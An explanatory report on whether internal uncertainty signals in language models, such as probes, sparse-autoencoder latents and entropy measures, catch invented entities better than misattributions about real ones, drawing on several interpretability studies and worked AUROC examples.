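# Internal uncertainty signals in language models and errors about real versus invented entities

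## Two kinds of error and the signals meant to catch them

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Some of what it writes is false, which researchers call hallucination. One way to look for hallucinations is to examine the numbers the model computes as it writes. How well this works may depend a good deal on the kind of error.

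Take three sentences that a model could produce about research on language technology:

1. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) proposed the Transformer and tested it on machine translation.
2. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced BERT.
3. "Tidal Gating for Low-Memory Translation" (Marlowe and Okonjo, 2018) introduced a translation model that fits on a phone.

Sentence 1 is true. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and reported results on English-to-German and English-to-French translation. Sentence 2 is false because Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, a model for language-understanding tasks, sixteen months later in *BERT*. The mistake is easy to make because BERT is a Transformer and its paper cites the 2017 one. Sentence 3 cites a paper that does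 not exist; the title and authors are made up for this example.

An entity is a named thing, such as a person, a company, a court case or, most often in this report, a published source. The tidal-gating paper is an invented entity. The BERT sentence is a misattribution, which attaches false content to a real entity. A wrong year or author in a reference to a real work is a citation error. People who study scientific publishing use the term "quotation error" for a statement that the cited source does not support, even when the statement contains no quotation.

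A reader who searches for the tidal-gating paper finds nothing and can conclude that it was invented. A search for "Attention Is All You Need" finds the paper, with the right authors and year, but doesn't test the claim the model made about it. Many readers would still spot the mistake about BERT because BERT is famous. If the model had instead written that the paper's larger models trained for twelve hours, a reader would have to find the right paragraph of the right section to learn that they trained for 3.5 days and that twelve hours is the figure for the base models.

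Automated checkers show the same divide. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a tool that looks up whether a cited work exists and whether its bibliographic details are right, but leaves checking the claim to other methods. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a procedure for dissertation examiners, includes a step that compares each claim with the cited passage. It recommends this step only for a sample of references, because it takes judgement and labour, while the earlier steps need only a lookup. Many people skip even the lookup. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, while 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

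### Tokens, layers, activations and probes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers using information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers for the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

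A model's activations, also called hidden states, are the numbers at each layer for each token. The model that Kazei (2026) examined most closely in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* is small by current standards, but it has 28 layers with 2,048 numbers per token at each. Kazei saves the activations for only one token per question, the last one before the answer begins. That is still 59,392 numbers, counting the input to the first layer.

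A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. To build one, researchers collect statements that they have labelled true or false, run the model on them and save the activations. They then fit one weight per number. For a linear probe the score is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The rule can be simpler still. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, averaged the activations for correct answers and for incorrect ones, and then asked which average a new answer lay closer to. After they had reduced the activations to a few well-chosen dimensions, this did about as well as a trained probe.

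A probe learns whatever separates its labelled examples, which may not be what its builder intended. If the true examples all concern famous papers and the false ones all cite invented papers, a probe can do very well by detecting famous names. Kazei describes a similar problem with dates. If the hard questions in a test all concern events after the model's training ended, a classifier can score well by detecting mentions of 2025. A high score also does not show that the model uses the pattern the probe detects for anything.

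### Signals read from the output

Other detectors ignore the activations and work from what the model produces.

Token probability is the signal that takes the least computation. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of the answer's first token as one measure of certainty and the gap between the two most likely tokens as another. Entropy uses the whole spread of probabilities, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and about 1.39 (with natural logarithms) when four tokens share it equally. Token probability and entropy both depend on wording as well as facts, so a model that splits its probability between "Google" and "Researchers at Google" looks uncertain even though the facts are not in doubt. Kazei found that tokens had an average probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in incorrect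 ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that the figure was useless for sorting individual answers.

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over the meaning of answers rather than their wording (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). The method samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model answers "Which paper introduced BERT?" five times. If all five answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. A three-to-two split gives 0.67, and five different papers give 1.61. The method requires running the model five times and grouping the answers. Farquhar and colleagues aim it only at errors that are arbitrary as well as incorrect. A model that names the same wrong paper all five times scores 0, the same as a model that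 is right all five times.

The last of these signals is stated confidence, or how sure the model says it is when asked. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it is true, called P(True).

The signals a person can use depend on their access to the model. Reading activations requires running the model on a machine the researcher controls. A customer who uses a model over the internet gets text and, with some providers, token probabilities.

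### Scoring a detector on ten statements

Most detectors give each statement a score, and a higher score means the statement is more likely to be false. Here are hypothetical scores for ten statements. Four are correct, three cite invented papers, and three wrongly attribute something to a real paper.

| Score | Statement |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Invented paper |
| 0.90 | Invented paper |
| 0.80 | Invented paper |
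| 0.60 | Correct |
| 0.50 | Misattribution |
| 0.35 | Correct |
| 0.30 | Misattribution |
| 0.20 | Correct |
| 0.15 | Misattribution |
| 0.10 | Correct |

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random error above a random correct statement. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. It is calculated by pairing every error with every correct statement and finding the share of pairs in which the error scores higher, with a tie counting as half. For example, six errors and four correct statements make 24 pairs. If the error scores higher in 18 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.75.

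Scoring the two kinds of error separately reveals a difference that the pooled figure hides. The detector ranks the invented papers correctly in all 12 of their pairs, for an AUROC of 1.0. It ranks the misattributions correctly in only 6 of 12, for an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what a user would notice. It is the share of errors a detector catches when it may wrongly flag only a set share of correct statements. With four correct statements, one false alarm is a false-positive rate of 25%. Flagging everything above 0.35 produces one false alarm and catches all three invented papers but only one of the three misattributions. Flagging at random at the same rate would catch a quarter of either kind of error on average. Real tests usually set the rate lower, often at 10%, and need far more than ten statements to measure it.

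Guessing can also produce an AUROC above 0.5 when researchers compute a score at every layer and report the best one, as they often do. Brzezinka (2026) tested this effect in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of four Polish language models, by shuffling the labels on 84 items to remove any real relationship between scores and labels. The best layer's AUROC still exceeded roughly 0.70 to 0.74 in one shuffle out of twenty.

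### The question

For the same model and the same detector, is the score for misattributed content as high as for invented entities? With AUROC as the measure, the quantity of interest is a difference:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{invented vs. correct}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{misattributed vs. correct})$$

Both terms use the same correct statements. In the table $\Delta$ is 0.5, whereas a detector that responded to falsehood as such would have a $\Delta$ near zero. Both terms must also use the same detector, because comparing a probe's result on invented papers with semantic entropy's result on misattributions would mix up the effect of the error type with the effect of the method. The model has to stay the same too, because models learn different facts. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a separate set of test questions for each model.

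Published tests often cannot answer the question, because of how they label errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked models for the catalogue number of a software weakness or an attack technique. They counted a response as wrong only if it contained a number missing from the catalogue. A real number for the wrong weakness passed as correct, so the task measures the detection of invented entities and nothing else. (Activations added only about 0.004 to the AUROC there, once a detector already had the output-side signals.)

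In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) separates invented institutions and mechanisms from factual errors that share vocabulary and names with the right answer, a distinction close to the one drawn here. Marín argues that methods which compare the meanings of texts numerically can catch the invented content but not the factual errors, because answers such as "Sydney" and "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital are too similar. Those methods use only the finished text, so the argument does not extend to activations. What activations can catch has to be determined by experiment.

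### Three meanings of "uncertainty"

Researchers use "uncertainty" for at least three conditions that don't always occur together. In this report, a model "knows" a fact if it reliably gives the right answer when someone asks plainly.

One condition is that the model does not recognise the name, as with the tidal-gating paper, which no training text can have mentioned. But a model can recognise a name while knowing little about it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) points out that a model may recognise an entity through one fact and fail to recall another. The activations of Brzezinka's smallest model separated famous athletes from fabricated ones almost perfectly, yet under strict grading the model gave no fully correct answers about the 42 famous ones. Some of those answers failed because they were cut short. More often the small models committed misattribution, identifying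 the person correctly but adding invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

Another condition is that the model does not know the requested fact. A model may recognise "Attention Is All You Need" but not know that its experiments used eight graphics processors. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* uses P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", for the probability that a model knows the answer. A model can estimate this probability before considering any particular answer.

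The remaining condition is that the answer is wrong. P(True) estimates the probability that an answer is correct. A model can answer correctly by chance without having learned the fact, or answer wrongly despite having learned it.

For a statement about an invented paper, the name is unfamiliar, there is no fact to know, and the answer is wrong, so a detector that measures any one of these three conditions will flag it. The BERT sentence is also wrong, but any model trained broadly on computer science will recognise the 2017 paper and has probably learned where BERT came from. Only a signal that tracks whether the answer is wrong can catch this error.

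Language models do not always show low confidence when they are wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues started with trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They added a harmless preamble, such as a message from a child working on a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. They then chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above this threshold.

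Detectors that rely on uncertainty can also get credit for flagging replies that already warn the reader. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts only confident errors as hallucinations and excludes replies such as "I don't know". Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average scores to those excluded replies.

One explanation for confident errors about familiar names is that they come from what the model has learned about those names. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which constantly appear together in training text. This link can help a model say correctly that Obama taught law in Chicago, but it can also lead the model to say he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. They call a false answer an associated hallucination if it depends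 strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. An unassociated hallucination depends little on such learning, as when a model supplies a birthplace for someone it has never read about. In their tests, the usual detectors did much worse on associated hallucinations. The BERT sentence looks like a good candidate for an associated hallucination, given how often the two papers appear side by side. A false claim about an obscure real paper would also be a misattribution, but it could easily be unassociated.

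## How a model registers that it knows a name

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations at one layer as a sum of a few patterns from a very large stock. It turns the activations $x$ for one token into a longer list of numbers $a$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

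$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and nonzero numbers in $a$, so only a few of those numbers are active for any one token. Researchers call each number in $a$ a latent, and work out what it responds to by looking at the text that activates it. Each latent $j$ has a direction $d_j$, the pattern it adds to the sum. In steering, researchers add a multiple of that direction while the model runs, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_j$, to see how it affects the output.

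### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that respond to whether a model knows a name. They worked mainly with the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Because every name came from Wikidata, the unknown entities were real things that the model could not describe, not invented ones.

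The researchers measured which latents were active at the last token of each name. For each latent, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. They then picked the latents with the highest minimum score across the four types of entity, which rules out a latent that works only for films. The most general latents were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one latent is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", so the response extends to invented names.

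Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these latents respond only to unlikely strings of characters. In a large sample of web text, they found almost no correlation (0.07 at most) between the latents' activity and the predictability of each token. They also tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. Depending on the model, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% to 76% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6% to 22%. Some of those titles may have appeared in the training text for other reasons, but a detector built on the unknown-entity latent alone would probably still miss many unfamiliar names. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later tested both latents of the smaller model on 800 names that had not been used to select the latents. The AUROC was 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent.

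Ferrando and colleagues tested steering on the chat version of the smaller model, which sometimes declines to answer questions about unknown entities. They asked it 100 such questions, and adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to nearly 100%. The unmodified model answered that the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin, but with enough steering it replied that it had no access to such information. The same direction made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In Llama, the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

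Part of the effect seems to work through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Attention consists of many units called heads, and some heads in Gemma 2 carry an entity's attributes from the last token of its name to the position where the answer will begin. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of them picks out "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. They attended less to a known name when Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to it, and more to an unknown name when they added the known-entity direction. In the larger Gemma model, the top unknown-entity latent barely outperformed random latents, though the second-best one did outperform them. If this account is right, the familiarity signal arises before the model has retrieved any particular fact, so it may affect whether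 retrieval happens but can't reflect whether the retrieved fact is correct.

### Steering beyond the normal range

Steering of this strength drives the unknown-entity latent to about 118, far above the values it reaches without steering. On the 400 questions in one of Che and Li's experiments, its median was about 5 and it never exceeded 32. With the original steering, Che and Li reproduced the main effect, raising refusals from 33% to 79%. When they changed the latent only at the last token of the name, a value near the top of its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. A value of about 118 raised them by 12 points.

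A similar check on the known-entity latent used pairs of names for the same thing. For example, the model answers questions about a video game more accurately when the prompt calls it "Battlefield Play4Free" than when it calls it "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activations at the common name into the prompt with the rare name recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none of it.

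So the information that makes a name useful to the model is present at the name, but not in that one latent. This is evidence against the idea that Ferrando and colleagues had found the switch that controls refusals. It is weaker evidence against using the latents as detectors, because a detector can read a signal that the model makes little use of.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the same behaviour in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used 30 million features, which are much like latents, to build a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model. This let them trace which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt. They tested their explanations by changing features in the original model.

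One of their prompts asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the format of a chat, the model completes the sentence with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess when the text so far calls for a sport. In a chat it apologises and says that it can't find a record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues explain the apology as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. It appears to do so for any question, which makes refusal the default.
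2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. These too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The features that favour naming a sport then prevail, and the model answers "Basketball".

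When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess. When they turned those features down for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

In this circuit, unfamiliarity is mostly the absence of recognition. The model doesn't need a feature for invented people, because the refusal stays in place when a name activates no specific features. The names of invented people and of real but obscure people should therefore affect the circuit in much the same way.

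### The paper that Karpathy did not write

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher in deep learning. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real and very famous, but its authors are Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

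Much the same circuit produced the Batson reply as the Batkin one. The "can't answer" features and two features for unknown names were active, and none of the known-answer features were. When Lindsey and colleagues turned the known-answer features on, the model hallucinated an answer for Batson as well.

For Karpathy, several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, although more weakly, and they suppressed the features that would have led to a refusal. Turning them down substantially brought the refusal back. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising Karpathy's name was enough to switch off the model's default refusal, even though the model did not know the answer. Having started to answer, it named a plausible paper from the right field.

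Both researchers have written papers, but the model could not correctly name one by either of them. It was more familiar with one researcher's name than the other's, and it misattributed a paper to the more familiar one. The researcher and the paper are both real, but the researcher did not write that paper, so the same mistake in a reference list would be a citation error.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. They had to change features by amounts large compared with their normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The Karpathy case is a single example, so it shows that this kind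 of failure can happen but not how often it does.

Experiments by Kazei on a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, also distinguish refusing from knowing. Pushing the activations in a "refusal" direction made most wrong answers begin like refusals, though only about a third of them became refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, so the direction affected how a reply began but not the knowledge behind it. Kazei also looked for a single feature that marks confident wrong answers and found none, as one would expect if the ordinary answering process simply produces a wrong answer when the fact is missing.

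### Familiarity by degrees

Karpathy's name activated the known-entity features less than Jordan's did, which suggests that familiarity can vary in strength. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, measured this with 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, divided into ten equal tiers by Polish Wikipedia views. The study added 240 fabricated names and asked twelve models questions of the form "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." A probe read the activations at the last token of the question, before the answer began. It was trained on fabricated names and names from the three most viewed tiers.

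A version of the probe separated new real names from new fabricated ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 in the largest model of each of four families. A classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 0.79. Spelling could therefore account for much of the result, but apparently not all of it.

The link between the score and popularity varied by model. Brzezinka measured it with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in the Bielik and PLLuM models, which were trained heavily on Polish text, and at most 0.11 in the multilingual Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models. Size made little difference within Qwen3, where the correlation was 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.11 at 14 billion. Additional training on Polish text raised it from 0.10 to 0.28 in one 12-billion-parameter model. Training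 data seems to matter more than model size, so a familiarity score for scientific papers may work well in one field and poorly in another.

Answers about popular names were also more accurate. The largest Bielik model was right 6% of the time about names in the least popular band and 68% of the time about names in the most popular one. Its familiarity scores were highest in the most popular band, but about a third of its answers there were still wrong.

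Brzezinka also steered refusals in Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four largest models that ever refused. The steering direction was the difference between the average activations for 42 famous athletes and for 84 obscure or fabricated ones. Pushing activations for the famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing activations for the others towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies. Random directions of the same strength ruined the text but never produced a refusal.

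The experiment used the same athletes to calculate the direction and to test it, and it applied the push to every token of the answer as well as the question. As with the Gemma 2 latents, the result shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to refuse. Something besides familiarity also affects the decision. Gemma-4-12B refused more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused in 1,600 answers each, even though their activations separated real names from fabricated ones just as well.

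### What a familiarity signal should catch

These findings suggest that a detector based on familiarity would flag the invented paper on tidal gating but miss the false claim that "Attention Is All You Need" introduced BERT.

For a signal read at the name, half of the prediction follows from how the models work. The activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token. Take these two claims:

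- "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) proposed the Transformer.
- "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced BERT.

The true and false claims in a pair are identical up to the end of the title, so the activations there are identical too, and so is any score calculated from them. If every false claim in a set is paired with a true one in this way, the AUROC for misattributions is exactly 0.5, however good the detector is at recognising names. If the same detector had an AUROC of 0.9 on invented papers, the difference $\Delta$ would be 0.4.

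The argument doesn't apply to a signal read at the end of a question, where the activations can reflect what the question asks as well as whom it is about. Brzezinka's earlier study of Bielik models provides some evidence on this case. Probes at that position recognised famous athletes almost perfectly but were much less informative about which of them a model would describe correctly. In the eight comparisons with enough correct and incorrect answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 with no consistent pattern, and picking the best layer inflates these figures.

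In the same study, famous athletes were as easy to tell from obscure real ones as from fabricated ones. A familiarity detector should therefore raise false alarms on true statements about obscure papers. It should also flag many false statements about these papers, but only because the papers are unfamiliar. It should be most likely to fail on false claims about well-known entities, where associated hallucinations are also most likely.

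The other half of the prediction, that models detect invented names, holds better for some names than for others. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up personal names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 5%. When the names nearly matched a public figure's, Sonnet took 66% of them for the real person and Gemini 95%. These figures are based on the models' stated answers, and their activations might distinguish the names better. Still, an invented paper with a conventional title and famous authors could look more familiar to a model than one by Marlowe and Okonjo.

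Familiarity may not be the only signal. Ferrando and colleagues found another latent in an older Gemma chat model, at the last token before the answer. It responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It separated the model's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. However, that figure pools questions about known and unknown entities. Models make more mistakes about entities they don't know, so a familiarity signal would also separate wrong answers from right ones to some extent.

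Once the word "BERT" appears, the activations at that token can reflect both the title and what the sentence says about it, so they can now differ between the true and false versions. If the model has learned where BERT came from, the conflict between that knowledge and the false claim might leave a trace there, and researchers have trained token-level probes that could detect it.

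## Evidence that the signals miss errors about well-known subjects

A signal read at the end of a question could in principle reflect more than how familiar a name is. Cheang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this, using two models. They took real people from Wikidata and wrote 12,293 unfinished sentences about their fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of Barack Obama is". Each of these facts has a single answer that is easy to check. The researchers left out facts such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from the name alone.

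The models were Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. Both showed the same pattern. The figures below are for LLaMA, which completed 3,506 sentences correctly and 8,787 incorrectly.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Earlier research suggests that a model recalls a fact about someone in three steps:

1. In the early layers, the model builds up information about the person at the tokens of the name.
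2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the sentence.
3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the requested fact and predicts the next token.

Cheang and colleagues interrupted the second step by running each sentence again with attention to the name blocked, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name barely changes the model's prediction of her father, that prediction can't depend much on anything the model has learned about her.

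Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities $P$ and the probabilities $Q$ after blocking:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence between the two predictions is zero if blocking changes nothing and about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if they have no tokens in common. The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. The 1,406 wrong answers above it counted as associated hallucinations, and the other 7,381 counted as unassociated.

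This threshold is demanding because some correct answers must also fall below the average for correct answers. Some of the "unassociated" errors therefore depended on the subject as much as many correct answers did.

Inside the model, associated errors looked very much like correct answers. Activations at the person's name were about the same size for both, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues also measured how similar the last-token activations were for different people, where 1 means they point in the same direction. By layer 25, this similarity had fallen from about 0.9 to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. When little information about the person reaches the last token, the activations there mostly reflect the wording of the sentence, which is the same for everyone.

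By two standard measures of clustering, unassociated errors are more clearly separated from correct answers than associated errors are. The silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.397 for unassociated errors against correct answers and 0.002 for associated errors. The Davies–Bouldin index, which is lower for better-separated groups, was 0.93 for unassociated errors and 14.22 for associated errors.

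### Detector scores for the two groups

Cheang and colleagues then tested several detectors on each group of errors. These are the AUROCs against correct answers:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Probe on attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
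| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each column, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested it on 200 of each. The differences for the probes are therefore not quite the $\Delta$ defined earlier, which requires a single detector. Separate training should have helped with associated errors, but the probe trained only on those errors still reached an AUROC of only 0.69. When they trained probes on a mixture, the probes still did better on unassociated errors, though their AUROC on those fell to about 0.8.

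At its strictest reported threshold, the last-token probe detected 84% of unassociated errors while wrongly flagging 4% of correct answers. For associated errors, it detected 43% while wrongly flagging 23% of correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the model itself to refuse. They trained it on 1,000 sentences that had led to unassociated errors, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 that it had completed correctly, each paired with its original answer. On new sentences, LLaMA refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It refused 29.5% of the sentences it had previously completed correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse before an associated error than before a correct answer.

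Training on associated errors instead barely helped. The model refused 33% of the sentences that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

### What the two groups have in common

Every person in the study was real, so naming the wrong father is a misattribution in either column of the table. The study compares two kinds of misattribution, one mostly about obscure people and the other mostly about well-known ones, and does not test invented entities. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors, 5% were correct and 1% were associated errors.

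In the last row of the table, the number of people who read someone's Wikipedia page separates unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, even though it contains no information about what a model said. Page views work this well because the correct answers are mostly about popular people. A probe that detected only familiarity could probably do about as well, so the probe's AUROC of 0.93 is weak evidence that it detects anything else.

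For associated errors, popularity scores 0.48. The people LLaMA was wrong about were as popular as the people it was right about, so familiarity can't separate the two groups. This makes the associated column a better test of whether activations reflect truth. The last-token probe scores 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, so the activations seem to contain some information beyond familiarity, though too little to be very useful in practice.

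A more serious problem is that Cheang and colleagues use attention to the name to decide which errors are associated, and then find that a probe on attention to the name can't distinguish those errors from correct answers. They acknowledge that this labelling makes some of their attention results expected. As independent support, they point out that corrupting the activations at the name, or at the last token, also affects associated errors and correct answers similarly. The experiment on the name is less independent than it sounds, because the name can influence the answer only through attention.

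The labelling may also contribute to the 0.49 for answer probability. Blocking the name can change a confident prediction more than one already spread over many tokens, so the sorting rule will tend to put confident errors in the associated group. A detector that looks for low confidence will do badly on those errors. The last-token probe and the refusal experiment are less exposed to this problem, but they use the same labels.

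Even for the most popular people, most errors were unassociated. 52% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so about seven in ten errors were of the kind that detectors are supposed to catch. It is unclear whether they would catch these errors, because the 0.93 comes mostly from errors about obscure people, and the study gives no separate score for unassociated errors about popular ones. The results support the claim that detectors miss some errors about well-known subjects, but don't show that they miss most of them.

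Both models are also small and date from 2024. A larger model stores information about more people, so a larger share of its remaining errors might be associated ones, but the study can't show whether this is true. It also doesn't cover long answers or models that reason before they reply.

### Familiarity and accuracy in four Polish models

Brzezinka's study of the Bielik models comes closer to comparing errors about real and invented entities, because it includes both wrong answers about famous people and fabricated names. The four models have 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, and the 7-billion one is a compressed version of a larger model. Brzezinka asked each model who 126 athletes were, of whom 42 were famous, 42 were real but obscure and 42 were fabricated. Brzezinka also asked about the same number each of cities, writers and musicians, but graded only the answers about athletes.

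Besides the usual probe, the study uses two measures that need no labelled examples. Both describe how widely activity spreads over the neurons in one layer. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, the first measure is

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The first measure equals 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and $1/n$ if $n$ neurons share it equally. The second is the entropy of the same $p_i$. The idea is that activity is concentrated in fewer neurons when a model recalls something than when it makes something up. Brzezinka measured all these signals at the last token of the question, before the answer began.

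Each model answered each question five times. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers about famous athletes, and an athlete counted as correct only if all five answers passed. Under the strict grading, an answer passed if it was factually correct. The lenient grading allowed omissions and answers that were cut short, but not a wrong sport or an invented major achievement. In the table below, "spread" is the better of the two unlabelled measures, and the last two columns use the lenient grading.

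| Model | Famous athletes correct, strict | Famous athletes correct, lenient | Famous vs. fabricated: spread | Famous vs. fabricated: probe | Wrong vs. right about famous: spread | Wrong vs. right about famous: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0.95 | 0.99 | too few | too few |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
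| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The familiarity signal is close to its maximum in the smallest model, while accuracy rises steeply with model size. If the signal measured accuracy, it should have been much weaker in the small models.

Most of the AUROCs in the last two columns are probably no better than chance, although they look higher. Picking the best layer inflates them, and these columns have only 42 items. The exception is the probe on the largest model, at 0.93, but that figure depends on just nine athletes the model got wrong, and Brzezinka calls it suggestive rather than established. In the 11B model, the gap between the two tasks is about 0.29 for the spread of activity but only about 0.07 for the probe. If that result held up in a larger sample, a probe on a good enough model could predict errors about famous people almost as well as it detects fabricated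 people.

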